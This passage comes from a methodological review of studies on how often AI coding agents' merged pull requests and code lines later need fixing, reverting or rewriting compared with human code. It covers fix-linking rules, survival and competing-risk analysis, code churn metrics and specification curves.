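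This lowers the human rate more than the agent rate, because people made 89% of the recorded fixes to human PRs but only 27% of those to agent PRs. If the sample contained half of the fixes that people made, and each missing fix belonged to a different merged PR, adding the missing fixes would raise the human rate from 2.34% to about 4.4% and the agent rate from 3.68% to about 4.7%, closing most of the gap. If the sample contained 90% of the fixes that people made, the ratio of the agent rate to the human rate would fall only from about 1.6 to about 1.5.

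Takerngsaksiri and colleagues argue that the comparison is valid because they applied the same linking rules to both groups. This is true only if the data cover both groups' repairs equally well, and nobody has measured the coverage. Comparing within repositories doesn't solve the problem, because the human repairs are missing there too. The excess of fixes on agent PRs is therefore less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) re-ran the design in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* and found an odds ratio of 0.86, not clearly different from 1, but they counted any later modification instead of verified fixes.

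### Who wrote the fixes

The same agent that wrote the original PR opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agent PRs. People opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened the rest. Copilot opened 38 of the 40 fixes to its own PRs. People's share was highest for Codex's PRs, at 38.4% of the fixes.

Agents also wrote most of the code in the fixes they opened, and developers added their own commits to these fixes less often than to agents' other work. Excluding Codex, which doesn't sign its commits, agents wrote every commit in 76.4% of the fix PRs, compared with 54.1% of all merged agent PRs.

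An agent can be credited with fixing its own mistake without having noticed it. For example, a developer may find that Devin's new login page rejects long passwords, describe the problem to Devin and merge the PR it opens. The developer may also choose Devin because it already does most of the project's small tasks.

Missing human PRs inflate the agents' share here as well. If the sample contains only half of the fixes that people made, the same agent's true share is about 55% instead of 69.6%. The 69.6% figure also covers only repairs, whereas Rahman and colleagues found that people make most of the later changes to agent code when all kinds of changes are counted.

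### Review before the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also checked whether anything visible at merge time distinguished the agent PRs that later needed a fix. With all repositories pooled, these PRs had spent slightly less time in review and had fewer review items than the other agent PRs. The difference in review items was small: in a random pair with one PR from each group, the PR that later needed a fix was 24 percentage points less likely to have more review items than to have fewer. The number of commits hardly differed.

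Comparing PRs within the same repository, and adjusting for the number of files they changed, gave different results. A PR with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix, and one with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds. A tenfold difference is large, since the median merged PR has between one and four commits, depending on the agent. In the fitted model, going from one commit to three multiplies the odds by about 1.7. Time in review no longer had a clear effect.

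Both patterns can be true at once. Suppose a fast-moving project gets one review comment on each easy PR and two on each hard one, and later fixes 5% of the easy PRs and 10% of the hard ones. A more careful project gets five comments on each easy PR and ten on each hard one, and later fixes 1% of the easy PRs and 2% of the hard ones. If each project merges 100 PRs of each kind, the 18 that need a fix have an average of 2.8 comments, while the others average 4.6. Yet within each project, the PRs with more comments need fixes more often.

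The pooled result therefore doesn't prove that light review let faults through. Projects that review lightly may also merge more experimental code, or change the same files so often that faults are found within days. Fewer review items also don't necessarily mean less reading, since reading done before the PR was opened leaves no record.

The within-repository result also does not show that review is useless or harmful. Reviewers probably comment more on changes that look risky, and difficult changes are more likely to need both several rounds of work before merging and a repair afterwards. The model controls for the number of files, but that is a poor measure of difficulty. A one-file change to how a shop calculates tax can be much harder to get right than a ten-file change to its colours. Reviewers who have commented on a PR may also know its code better and spot its faults sooner. In that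 case, careful review would lead to more recorded fixes even if there were no more mistakes.

### Fixes that name the change they correct

Sometimes a later change names the PR it corrects, so researchers don't have to infer the connection from shared files. Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix*, looked for references to the 33,596 agent PRs in the curated AIDev set and found them for 1,412 (4.2%). Of the 2,010 references, 1,922 were in changes by people and 88 were in changes by agents. The researchers read all 88 agent references and a sample of 125 human ones, 25 for each agent, and sorted them by purpose.

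| Purpose of the reference | Made by agents (88) | Made by people (sample of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the earlier change | 46% | 30% |
| Revert it | 11% | 9% |
| Retire some of its code | 11% | 2% |
| Add to it or update it | 27% | 48% |
| Give context | 4% | 9% |
| Other | 1% | 2% |

In one case, an agent's PR in pdfme, a tool for generating PDF files, fixed a type-conversion error in the PR just before it. Khemissi and colleagues conclude that people mainly build on agents' work while agents mainly correct it, since 68% of agents' references were corrective (the first three rows), compared with 41% of people's. But people made far more references, so if the sample is typical, they made nearly 800 corrective ones and agents made 60. Many of the people also had AI help, although the paper gives the share as 56.6% in one place and 43.4% in another.

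Some of these references don't involve accepted mistakes, because the set includes PRs that never merged. When Devin referred to an earlier PR, it did so within an hour in 96% of cases, which may often have been before anyone had accepted the first version.

References also miss most of the repairs that agents make. Agents referenced an earlier agent PR in order to fix it only about 40 times. In a smaller and more popular set of repositories, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified about 183 fixes in which an agent repaired its own merged PR. Agents usually seem to repair earlier PRs without mentioning them, so linking PRs by file is worthwhile despite its false matches.

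The references allow a rough check on the revert figures in the previous section. If the sampled shares hold for all 2,010 references, about 180 were reverts, which is under 1% of the roughly 24,000 merged agent PRs in the set. This estimate depends on only about 11 reverts in the human sample, and it misses any revert that doesn't name its target. Even so, it is much closer to the 0.6% in dotnet/runtime than to the 7.7% from Kraishan's same-file search for the five agents combined.

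### Repairs that the 30-day, same-file rule misses

A developer at the web shop from the first section might fix the missing orders by changing the warehouse's program to fetch orders directly from the database, instead of repairing the export. The faulty lines would remain but be harmless. The rule would miss this fix because it shares no file with the agent's PR. It would also miss a fix made as part of a larger feature, because AIDev would label that PR as a feature, and a fix committed straight to the main branch, because it would have no PR.

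Tracing individual lines through the history makes it easier to tell which earlier change a fix corrects, but it misses repairs that leave the faulty lines unchanged. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared line tracing with a simpler rule that attributes the fault to whichever commit last touched the same file. For 357 files in human bug fixes, the two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether the faulty change came from AI or a person. This agreement is not strong support for the simpler rule, because that rule attributed the fault to AI in only 2% of cases and line tracing did so even less often. A method that always attributed the fault to a person would therefore have agreed with line tracing at least 98% of the time.

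Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, linked fixes to faults more rigorously. They looked for pairs of PRs in which the second fixed a defect introduced by the first, to test whether agents given the first task would avoid that defect. They searched 35 popular repositories for statements such as "broken by" with a PR number. If developers had left no such statement, the researchers used SZZ to trace the repaired lines to an earlier PR. They then used language models to remove pairs in which SZZ had picked the wrong PR or the second PR didn't fix a defect that the first PR's author could have foreseen.

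Finally, the researchers required the second PR's tests to fail on the code as the first PR had left it and to pass once the second PR was applied. This proves that the defect existed after the first merge, but the evidence that the first PR caused it comes only from the references, the line tracing and the models' judgement. Of 11,609 candidate pairs, 492 passed every check. The researchers rejected many pairs for practical reasons, such as missing tests or old code that no longer ran, so this share is not an estimate of how many candidate fixes are real.

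In the 212 pairs used for the test, the median time between the two PRs was 88 days, and the longest was more than three years. A 30-day search would have missed most of these repairs. The pairs are not specific to agents, and the selection may favour slower repairs because it excludes reverts, which tend to come early. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes in their 30-day window came in the first week, but a search that stops at day 30 can't show how many come later.

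One of the pairs comes from pytest, a program for testing Python code. A contributor changed how pytest recognises virtual environments, the separate folders that hold each project's installed packages. The new version looked for a standard marker file, and it merged after tests and a review. But environments created with conda, a package manager, don't contain that file, so pytest started running tests that belonged to installed packages. Users had reported widespread breakage by day 23, and a second PR fixed it on day 25. If users had taken another week to notice, a 30-day search would have counted the first PR as sound.

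## Corrective maintenance of agent code in 182 projects

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes for only 30 days and could miss repairs people made outside their sample of PRs. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, avoided both limits by collecting every commit that 182 GitHub projects merged between May 2025 and May 2026. They followed each added line until a later commit changed or deleted it or the period ended.

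The projects come from Agents in the Wild, a public dataset of agent PRs separate from AIDev. Xia and Miller started with 2,860 projects that had at least ten stars. They kept those with at least ten agent PRs and at least three months of agent activity, and dropped 17 that were too large to analyse. The average remaining project had 170 commits that carried an agent's name, email address or co-author signature, and 1,861 that the study counted as human. These commits cover every kind of work, and the study has no separate result for lines that agents wrote to fix bugs.

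### Following a line and labelling its end

Suppose an agent's commit adds lines 40 to 43 to the web shop's order export. The next commit inserts ten lines at the top of the file, so the tracker updates the position of the agent's lines to 50 to 53. When a later commit changes line 51, the tracker marks that line as ended and records which commit ended it. It continues to track the other three lines.

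This replay of the history is fast but can get line positions wrong, so Xia and Miller checked it with git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file. If blame still attributed a line to its original commit at the end of the period, they counted the line as surviving. Otherwise, they ran blame on earlier versions to find the first commit that changed it.

Most lines of code are changed or deleted for reasons unrelated to a fault. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) tracked lines in 120 TypeScript projects. In one sample, a little over half of the lines had been changed or deleted by the end of the period studied. Nearly half of those were deleted with their whole file or in an edit that removed more than twenty lines from the file, usually because of a decision about a whole module or feature.

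Xia and Miller sorted the later commits by purpose. They counted bug fixes, security fixes and reverts as corrective maintenance. The other classes were dependency updates, new features and similar additions, preventive work such as tidying and testing, and management tasks such as releases. A program scored each commit for each purpose, using the types of file changed, prefixes such as "fix:" and keywords in the first line of the commit message. If no single purpose scored highest, a language model chose one from the full message and the file names. One of the researchers labelled 100 commits by hand, and the program's labels matched almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94). But neither the program nor the model read the changed code, so the labels depend on how developers describe their work.

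Researchers used corrective commits to measure code quality before coding agents were in use. Amit and Feitelson (2020), in *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric*, calculated the share of commits that fixed bugs in 7,557 active GitHub projects. They estimated that the worst tenth of projects spend at least six times as much effort on fixing bugs as the best tenth. Because the share of corrective commits describes a whole project, it can't show whose code needed repair. Line tracking adds that information by tracing each corrective commit back to the lines it changed and the people or agents who wrote them.

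### Survival analysis

In Xia and Miller's data, 75.8% of agent lines survived to the end of the period, compared with 65.6% of human lines. The agent lines were younger on average and had less time to change, so their higher survival rate doesn't mean that agent code lasts longer.

A small example shows how much the age of code can matter. Suppose every unchanged line has a 10% chance of changing each month, whoever wrote it. People add 1,000 lines six months before a study ends, and an agent adds 1,000 lines two months before the end. When the study ends, about 531 of the human lines and 810 of the agent lines are unchanged, although both faced the same monthly risk.

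Survival analysis removes this distortion. Medical researchers use it to compare patients who joined a trial at different times. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the basic ideas for cancer studies. A patient who is still well when the trial ends is "censored", which means the analysis counts the time during which doctors observed that patient, without assuming when a relapse might come. In the example, the 810 unchanged agent lines are censored at two months.

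The hazard is the rate at which lines that have lasted to a given age then change. Of the agent's 1,000 lines, 100 change in the first month, and 90 of the remaining 900 change in the second. The hazard is 10% in both months, the same as for the human lines, so the hazard ratio is 1. If the agent's lines had changed at 15% a month, the ratio would be 1.5.

Xia and Miller estimated their ratios with a Cox model that compared agent and human lines of the same age in the same repository and adjusted for file type (source code, tests, documentation or other).

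Censoring can bias the results unless the censored lines would later have behaved like the older lines, which researchers could watch for longer. For agents this is uncertain, because lines added in spring 2026 probably came from newer models than lines added in summer 2025. Xia and Miller repeated the analysis from August 2025 onwards, when agents and people were both well represented, and found similar gaps between them. This makes it less likely that the earlier start of the human data distorted the result, but it doesn't show what will happen to the newest lines.

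If a developer deletes a faulty line while removing an old feature, no bug fix will ever touch it. Statisticians call such mutually exclusive outcomes competing risks, and they complicate the comparison between agent and human code. Suppose that bug fixes change 2% of the remaining lines each month in both groups, while other work changes a further 8% of the agent lines and 28% of the human ones. After six months, bug fixes have changed about 94 of 1,000 agent lines and 59 of 1,000 human lines. The remaining agent lines were no more likely to need a fix in any given month, but there were more of them because other work had changed fewer.

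A Cox model for bug fixes alone drops each line from the comparison once something else has changed it, and in this example it gives a ratio of 1. The main alternative, the Fine–Gray model, keeps those lines in the group at risk, as *Statistical models versus machine learning for competing risks* explains. The Fine–Gray ratio reflects the share of all lines that bug fixes eventually change, so in this example it would be well above 1.

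### More repairs at a similar overall rate of change

| Later change to the line | Hazard ratio, agent against human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Any corrective change | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82–1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |

Overall, agent lines did not change significantly sooner than human lines, but corrective commits changed them at a rate about 49% higher. Most of that excess came from bug fixes, which had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines within 180 days. Bug fixes are a small part of all later changes, so even a 50% excess has little effect on the overall rate. Agent lines were also about half as likely as human lines to be changed by a commit that tidied formatting.

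The 46% for corrective maintenance in Xia and Miller's introduction comes from the Fine–Gray ratio of 1.46; the Cox ratio is 1.49. The two are close because other kinds of work changed agent and human lines at similar rates, unlike in the example above. *Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses* recommends using a Fine–Gray ratio mainly to see which group is higher, and judging the size of the difference from the actual shares. For bug fixes, those shares are 4.0% and 2.7%.

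The revert result is too imprecise to be useful. The interval for how often projects revert agent lines runs from just over half the human rate to three and a half times the human rate, which is too wide to resolve the disagreement between the revert counts from dotnet/runtime and AIDev.

The excess of bug fixes is more informative, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a similar ratio (1.62) in different data. Missing human repairs might explain their result but not Xia and Miller's, because Xia and Miller had every commit from their 182 projects. But both intervals start barely above 1. Xia and Miller's p-value for corrective maintenance is roughly 0.03. A strict correction for the five classes of maintenance they tested would require a p-value below 0.01, although corrective maintenance was the class of most interest from the start.

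The 4.0% is also a share of lines, so it doesn't give the share of accepted changes that were wrong. If an agent's 40-line fix contains one faulty condition, the repair may change only that line, 2.5% of the fix. Another repair may rewrite a whole function to correct one line. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 15% of bug fixes also contained unrelated changes.

Some of the repairs may have happened before anyone accepted the code. A PR often contains several commits, and a project can keep them separate when it merges instead of combining them into one. One commit may then add a function and the next correct it after a failed test. Both enter the main history together, so the correction looks like a repair of merged code. Xia and Miller do not describe excluding such pairs. The gap between agent and human lines opens almost immediately after the merge, as it would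 if agents' PRs contained more of these pairs than people's. Obvious faults that users noticed at once would produce the same gap.

Agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines, and people made the rest. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, people opened only 27% of the verified fixes to agent PRs. Lines and PRs aren't directly comparable, but the higher human share in the 182 projects is consistent with the suspicion that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' sample missed many human repairs.

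Agents made a large share of these repairs, which could also affect the labels. He and colleagues noted that AI tools write more regular titles than people do. If agents begin their fixes with "fix:" more consistently, a program that looks for that prefix will find more of the repairs to agent code, even if human code needs just as many. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the labelling method determined whether agent code appeared to need more repairs or fewer.

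Xia and Miller acknowledge that unmarked AI help in commits counted as human probably narrows the measured gap between agent and human code. They also did not adjust for task difficulty. A new payment system and a renamed variable count as the same kind of work if both are in source files, so the excess corrective maintenance of agent code could partly reflect which tasks people gave to agents.

### Repairs after the agents' share rises

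Xia and Miller also looked at whether projects do more corrective work as agents write more of their code. They compared each month's share of corrective commits with the agents' share of the code at the end of the previous month. When the agents' share was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit was corrective were about 8% higher (odds ratio 1.08, interval 1.05 to 1.12). In a project where 20% of commits are corrective, this would raise the figure to about 21.3%.

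People's own commits showed nearly the same increase, with an odds ratio of 1.09. Xia and Miller take this as a sign that agent code creates more repair work for human developers. The increase could also come from agents taking over feature work. Suppose a team makes 80 feature commits and 20 bug fixes a month, and an agent then takes over 30 of the feature commits. Bug fixes rise from 20% to 29% of the team's own commits, although the team fixes no more bugs than before.

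That explanation doesn't account for the rise in corrective commits from people and agents combined. But those commits include repairs to old human code, which may become more common when agents make small fixes easier. The model adjusts for the number of commits and each project's usual level of repairs, but Xia and Miller mention no adjustment for the calendar month, and the agents' share of the code tended to grow over the year. Anything else that made repairs more frequent or easier to recognise that year could therefore look like an effect of agent code.

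### Merging without review

The study's most direct evidence about review comes from comparing 177 of the projects. For each project, Xia and Miller calculated a hazard ratio for how much sooner agent lines changed than human lines, which they call the project's agentic maintenance burden. They tested whether six project characteristics predicted this burden, including technical debt (a score for code that is costly to maintain), the number of contributors and the share of merged PRs that received no review.

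Only the share of PRs merged without review had a statistically significant association with the burden. In the fitted model, a project that reviewed no PRs would have 1.75 times the burden of one that reviewed them all. Each additional 10 percentage points of PRs merged without review corresponds to a burden about 6% higher (1.75^0.1 ≈ 1.06). A project that skipped review for 80% of its PRs would have a burden about 40% higher than one that skipped it for 20%.

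Xia and Miller see this as part of a wider mismatch between how fast agents produce code and how fast human reviewers can understand it, though they acknowledge that they did not measure the mismatch directly. They argue that asking people to review faster would let more faults through, and that handing review to AI would remove the last point at which a person controls what enters the project. They conclude that toolmakers should design agents to respect the limits of human reviewers.

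The association only weakly supports the idea that reviewers stop faulty agent code, because the burden counts every later change to a line, including new features and deletions. Projects that skip review may be early prototypes in which developers ask agents for rough versions and soon replace them. Review may also only change when the work happens. For example, if no reviewer asks for clearer names before the merge, somebody may make that improvement a week later, which raises the burden even though the code never had a fault.

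The no-review share also includes human PRs, so a project could review every agent PR carefully and still have a high share because its maintainers merge their own work unreviewed. In their discussion, Xia and Miller nevertheless treat projects with a high share as ones that merge agent code without review. Even if most of them do, a pattern across projects might not hold for individual changes. A project's unreviewed PRs might be its safest, such as spelling corrections, while the lines that developers later rewrite come from reviewed PRs.

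The estimate of 1.75 is uncertain. Its interval runs from 1.01 to 3.04, so the increase for each 10 points could be from about 0.1% to 12%. Together, the six characteristics explain 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller chose them after exploring the data and screening a longer list, whereas *COSMOS-E*, a guide to combining medical studies, advises researchers to choose such variables in advance to reduce the risk of false positives. Xia and Miller also write that weaker testing, like missing review, was associated with a higher burden. But in their table, the estimated burden was higher in projects where test files made up more of the changes, though the interval includes no effect.

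Xia and Miller attribute practically all the variation in burden to real differences between projects rather than chance. That conclusion depends on an accurate margin of error for each project. A commit that removes a feature can delete hundreds of lines at once, and an analysis that counts each line as separate evidence will understate its uncertainty. In Gurov's data, nine of fifteen effects appeared significant only when he treated lines as independent. Xia and Miller avoided this problem in their main results by calculating uncertainty across repositories. They don't describe a similar correction within each project, so some of the differences they regard as real may be noise.

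Earlier research on human code gives mixed support for a link between review and later defects. Xia and Miller argue that lighter review removes fewer defects, citing McIntosh and colleagues, who found that participation in reviews was related to defects after release. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reanalysed the same data, added data from Google's Chrome browser and did not reproduce that finding. The number of earlier defects, module size and the number of authors were the best predictors, and adding review measures barely improved the model.

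A better test would compare reviewed and unreviewed agent PRs of similar difficulty within the same project and count only later repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues came closer by comparing PRs within repositories, and found that agent PRs with more review comments needed fixes more often.

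## Code churn and how the measurement decides the result

Xia and Miller could separate repairs from other work because they sorted every later commit by purpose. Much of the public debate about AI-written code relies on churn, a cruder measure that counts rewritten lines regardless of why they were changed. The best-known figures come from a report by GitClear (2024), a company that sells software for analysing developers' work. In the report, churn is the share of lines that developers undo or change within two weeks of writing them. The company analysed 153 million lines changed between January 2020 and December 2023 and projected that churn in 2024 would be double the 2021 level, its pre-AI baseline.

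Under this definition, the two weeks start when a developer writes the line, which may be before the project accepts it. If a reviewer asks for changes and the developer rewrites ten lines before the merge, those lines could count as churn even though the review worked.

GitClear also could not tell from the code which lines AI had written. According to LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025), a set of slides on GitClear's data, the yearly figures for AI adoption came from surveys by Stack Overflow and JetBrains, and GitClear was only then starting to collect data from AI providers. A rise in churn across all code has many possible explanations. Suppose a company's churn rises from 4% to 5.5% in the year AI starts writing a quarter of its code. This could happen because AI-written lines churn at 10% while human lines stay at 4%, or because the whole team began pushing rough work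 earlier and tidying it afterwards, so that all lines churn at 5.5%.

GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* lists a January 2026 finding that heavy AI users produce 4 to 10 times as much durable code (code that nobody deletes or rewrites within weeks) as non-users, and 9 times as much churn. Whether heavy users have a higher rate of churn depends on where they fall in that range. If 5% of a non-user's lines churn, a heavy user with 9 times the churn would have a rate of about 10.6% with 4 times the durable code, but only 4.5% with 10 times as much. GitClear adds that the gap in output partly reflects which developers use AI most. It estimates that most engineers produce roughly 10% more durable code than in 2022.

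GitClear's 2026 study with GitKraken, which makes Git tools, covers 623 million code changes. LeadDev reports that AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of the total and that duplicated code was 81% more common than before AI. Duplication can make later repairs harder because a developer may fix one copy and miss another, but the 81% figure doesn't measure how many changes were wrong. GitClear gains customers when managers worry about code quality, so its figures need independent checks.

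### Before and after a project admits to using AI

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, tested GitClear's claim one project at a time. They searched 14,785 established GitHub repositories for places where developers acknowledged using ChatGPT or Copilot, and treated the date of the first acknowledgement as the date the project adopted AI. For 151 projects, they measured the share of each commit's lines that somebody changed again within 14 days, and compared the 360 days before adoption with the 360 days after.

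This share rose significantly between the two periods in 33 projects and fell significantly in 87. A fall after adoption may only continue an earlier decline, so Xiao and colleagues also fitted a trend to each project's weekly churn and looked for a break at the adoption date. They found a significant break in 30 of 149 projects, 15 upward and 15 downward. They conclude that churn did not generally rise.

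They also suggest that using AI to generate code leads to more rework than using it for other tasks, but the evidence for this is thin. Line churn changed significantly in 15 of 84 projects that used AI to generate code, and it fell in six of those 15. It changed significantly in 4 of the 14 projects that used AI to optimise code, which is a larger share.

The study uses a date for each project instead of survey data, but it still doesn't identify the AI-written lines. A team may have used Copilot for a year before anyone mentioned it, and one acknowledged function is weak evidence about the rest of the code. The churn figures are also hard to interpret. In the average commit before adoption, 68% of the lines changed again within two weeks but only 17% of the files did, although a line can't change unless its file does. Both figures could be right if most of a commit's lines are in a few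 frequently changed files. The study gives good reason to doubt a general rise in churn, but it doesn't show how long AI-written code lasts.

Researchers also use the word "churn" for different things. In *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it for the lines a commit adds plus the lines it deletes, so more churn just means larger commits. They studied 608 projects before and after the first saved conversation with a coding assistant and found no broad decline in quality. Bug fixes rose from 9.6% to 16.9% of the average project's commits, mainly because developers made fewer commits of other kinds. The average number of bug-fix commits fell slightly, from 17.3 to 16.1, while total commits fell from 19.2 to 7.7 a month.

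### Following the lines of merged agent PRs

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) studied PRs whose origin, agent or human, was known. If GitClear's worry applied to coding agents, projects would soon rewrite or delete the agent code they had merged. The study followed the 854,139 lines added by 1,470 agent PRs and 1,332 human PRs in 215 AIDev repositories, from the merge until each line was first changed or until the end of 2025. Its main analysis compared agent and human lines within the same repository and gave every PR equal weight.

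They separated Devin, which takes on whole tasks, from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which they call human-supervised because a developer typically starts and reviews the work. These labels are based on how companies offer the products, not on how closely anyone watched a particular PR.

Within 14 days of the merge, projects had changed 8.3% of the lines from human-supervised agents, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of those written by people. Over the whole period, the rate of change was 24% lower for lines from human-supervised agents than for human lines (hazard ratio 0.76), while Devin's lines did not clearly differ from human lines (0.95). For bug fixes, which most field studies don't report separately, lines from human-supervised agents had a hazard ratio of 0.75 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.98).

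The result is less firm than it looks. Human-supervised PRs merged later in the year than the others, and when Rahman and colleagues compared only PRs merged in the same repository and month, the ratio rose to 0.96 (0.74 to 1.24). Human edits may also explain some of the durability. In an audit of 325 merged agent PRs, people and the agent both made substantive changes in 22%, and people made all of the substantive changes in another 6%.

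When every line counted equally instead of every PR, the difference between agents and people was no longer significant. That sensitivity led Rahman and colleagues to return to the same lines later in 2026. They identified nine decisions that a study of merged code has to make:

- how to follow a line through later edits
- which files to include
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or PRs
- which edits count as changes
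- how to label the purpose of a change
- whether to compare code across repositories or only within them
- how to calculate the margin of error
- how long to watch
- how to identify who made a later change

### False changes and other people's files

The simplest way to track a line is by its number. If an agent's line is number 40 and somebody inserts ten lines above it, the tracker records a change because line 40 now contains different code. It also treats a renamed file as a deletion of every line in it. The alternative is to have Git compare versions of the code and infer where each line moved, which can go wrong when the same file contains two identical lines.

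On the same sample of lines, tracking by line number made 64.5% of human-written lines appear changed, compared with 29.0% when Rahman and colleagues tracked lines by identity. One of them read the history of 300 lines by hand and found that only about 36% of the changes recorded by line number were real, compared with about 99% of those recorded by identity. The false changes inflated the human figure more than Devin's, so tracking by line number lowered Devin's hazard ratio from 1.29 to 0.99, though neither value differed significantly from 1.

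The choice of files had a larger effect. Many repositories contain "vendored" code, which is third-party code copied into the project, and generated files that a tool rebuilds. Rebuilding such a file can change thousands of lines without anyone editing them. Human PRs contained 96% of the dataset's vendored and generated lines, most of them in a single bundled file. With these files included, projects appeared to change 46.5% of human lines and about 21% of agent lines, which gave both groups of agents a hazard ratio below 0.4. Without them, the human figure fell to 25.0% and both ratios rose to about 0.9. Including such files in a study might therefore make agent code look more durable, when the difference mostly reflects how often projects rebuild generated files.

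Excluding cosmetic edits mattered less. Almost 19% of the edits to a line's content changed only the spacing, but ignoring edits that left the code's structure intact never reversed a result.

### One huge PR

A single large PR can reverse a comparison of churn rates between an agent and people. Suppose an agent opens ten PRs. Nine add 100 lines each, and developers later change 40 lines in each of them. The tenth adds 9,100 lines of ready-made templates, of which developers change only 2%. People also open ten PRs of 100 lines each, and developers change 25 lines in each. The agent's churn rate is about 5% when all its lines are pooled but about 36% when averaged per PR, while the human rate is 25% by either method.

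Developers have changed 542 of the agent's 10,000 lines, or 5.4%, compared with 25% of the human lines, so the agent's code looks far more durable when changes are counted by line. It looks less durable when they are averaged by PR, because developers have changed an average of 36.2% of each agent PR and 25% of each human PR. Both calculations are correct. The first gives every line equal weight, and most lines are templates, while the second gives every PR equal weight.

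Devin's code in the real data has the same problem. One PR to pdfme, the PDF tool, added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of the Devin lines in the study, and developers changed only 4.8% of that PR's lines. Devin's hazard ratio depends heavily on how much influence that PR has. The comparisons below are across all repositories.

| How the analysis counts Devin's code | Hazard ratio against human code | 95% interval |
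|---|---|---|
| Each line once | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
| Each line once, without the pdfme PR | 1.42 | 0.87–2.34 |
| Each line once, only PRs with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | 1.00–2.90 |
| Each PR once | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
| Each block of added lines once | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |

The result in the third row seems to come from which PRs were counted, not from faults in Devin's code taking eight months to appear. Requiring eight months of follow-up excludes 142 later PRs, including the one in pdfme. When Rahman and colleagues dropped those PRs and watched the rest for only five months, the ratio was 1.72, practically the same as in the third row.

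Their first study had weighted each PR equally to avoid this problem. The better weighting depends on the question. Counting lines is better for a maintainer who wants to know how much of the code base will need editing, while counting PRs is probably better for one deciding whether to accept the next PR.

### Lines that change together

The intervals in the table are wide, even though the study covers hundreds of thousands of lines, because one commit often changes many lines at once. Devin's interval in the first row, 0.43–1.89, allows for the tendency of lines in a repository to change together. A model that treats lines as independent gives an interval of 0.88–0.91, which would look like strong evidence that Devin's lines last slightly longer.

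The choice of repository can reverse the comparison between agent and human code. In wandb/weave, developers changed 17% of 332 lines from human-supervised agents and 93% of 296 human lines. In lyqht/mini-qr, they changed 73% of 30 agent lines and 1% of 1,068 human lines.

Comparing agents with people in the same repository removes differences between projects but leaves less data. Only 31 repositories contained both Devin and human code, so the comparison could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that Devin's code lasts as long as people's.

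### Results from 88 analyses

Rahman and colleagues built a specification curve, which runs every reasonable combination of choices and shows the results side by side, so that readers don't have to rely on one combination. They combined different trackers, sets of files, units and definitions of a change, both across repositories and within them, which gave 44 analyses for human-supervised agents and 44 for Devin. The table counts the results after allowing for lines in the same repository changing together.

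| Code compared with human code | Lasts longer | No clear difference | Changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised agents, across repositories | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Human-supervised agents, within repositories | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin, across repositories | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin, within repositories | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Code from human-supervised agents lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, and was estimated to last longer in 42. The analyses aren't independent because they use many of the same lines, so Rahman and colleagues repeated them 500 times with shuffled labels for who had opened each PR. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced as many "lasts longer" results, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

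The count of 24 still gives every analysis equal weight, which not all of them deserve. Some track lines by number, even though most changes recorded that way were false, and some include vendored files. Without the analyses that include vendored files, the count is 15 of 28, still just over half.

The finding also applies mainly to Copilot. Within repositories, Copilot's lines changed at 0.65 times the human rate (0.46 to 0.95), while the intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1. In dotnet/runtime, people had added commits to more than half of Copilot's merged PRs. If people do the same in other repositories, that could help explain why Copilot's code lasts.

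The way a study calculates uncertainty can determine its result for Devin. If lines of code were treated as independent, 15 of the 22 comparisons across repositories would show Devin's code changing sooner than people's. Only three did once the analysis accounted for lines coming from the same repository, and shuffling the labels produced three or more such results about a third of the time. The data therefore do not establish whether Devin's code changes sooner or later than people's.

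### Why the code changed

Deciding which later changes were repairs is another source of error. In their first study, Rahman and colleagues classified commits by keywords, including "auth" for security work. If the program matched parts of words, it found "auth" in "Co-authored-by", the line that agents add to their commits. Preventive work, which includes security and testing, then appeared to make up 29.7% of changes to agent code and 18.8% of changes to human code. Matching whole words reduced these figures to 3.9% and 3.5%.

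A program that relies on a developer's own wording can also misclassify a commit. One commit in the lingo.dev project, labelled "fix:", restyled 128 lines of Devin's code to pass an automated style check. Keyword rules count it as a bug fix, but two of the three language models in the second study classified it as an improvement to existing code.

Rahman and colleagues checked both methods against 618 commits that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. The keyword rules agreed poorly with the hand labels (a kappa of 0.38). The three language models reached 0.69 to 0.71, about the same as the 0.68 between two people who labelled 100 of the commits. Only the keyword rules showed a difference between why projects changed Devin's code and why they changed human code.

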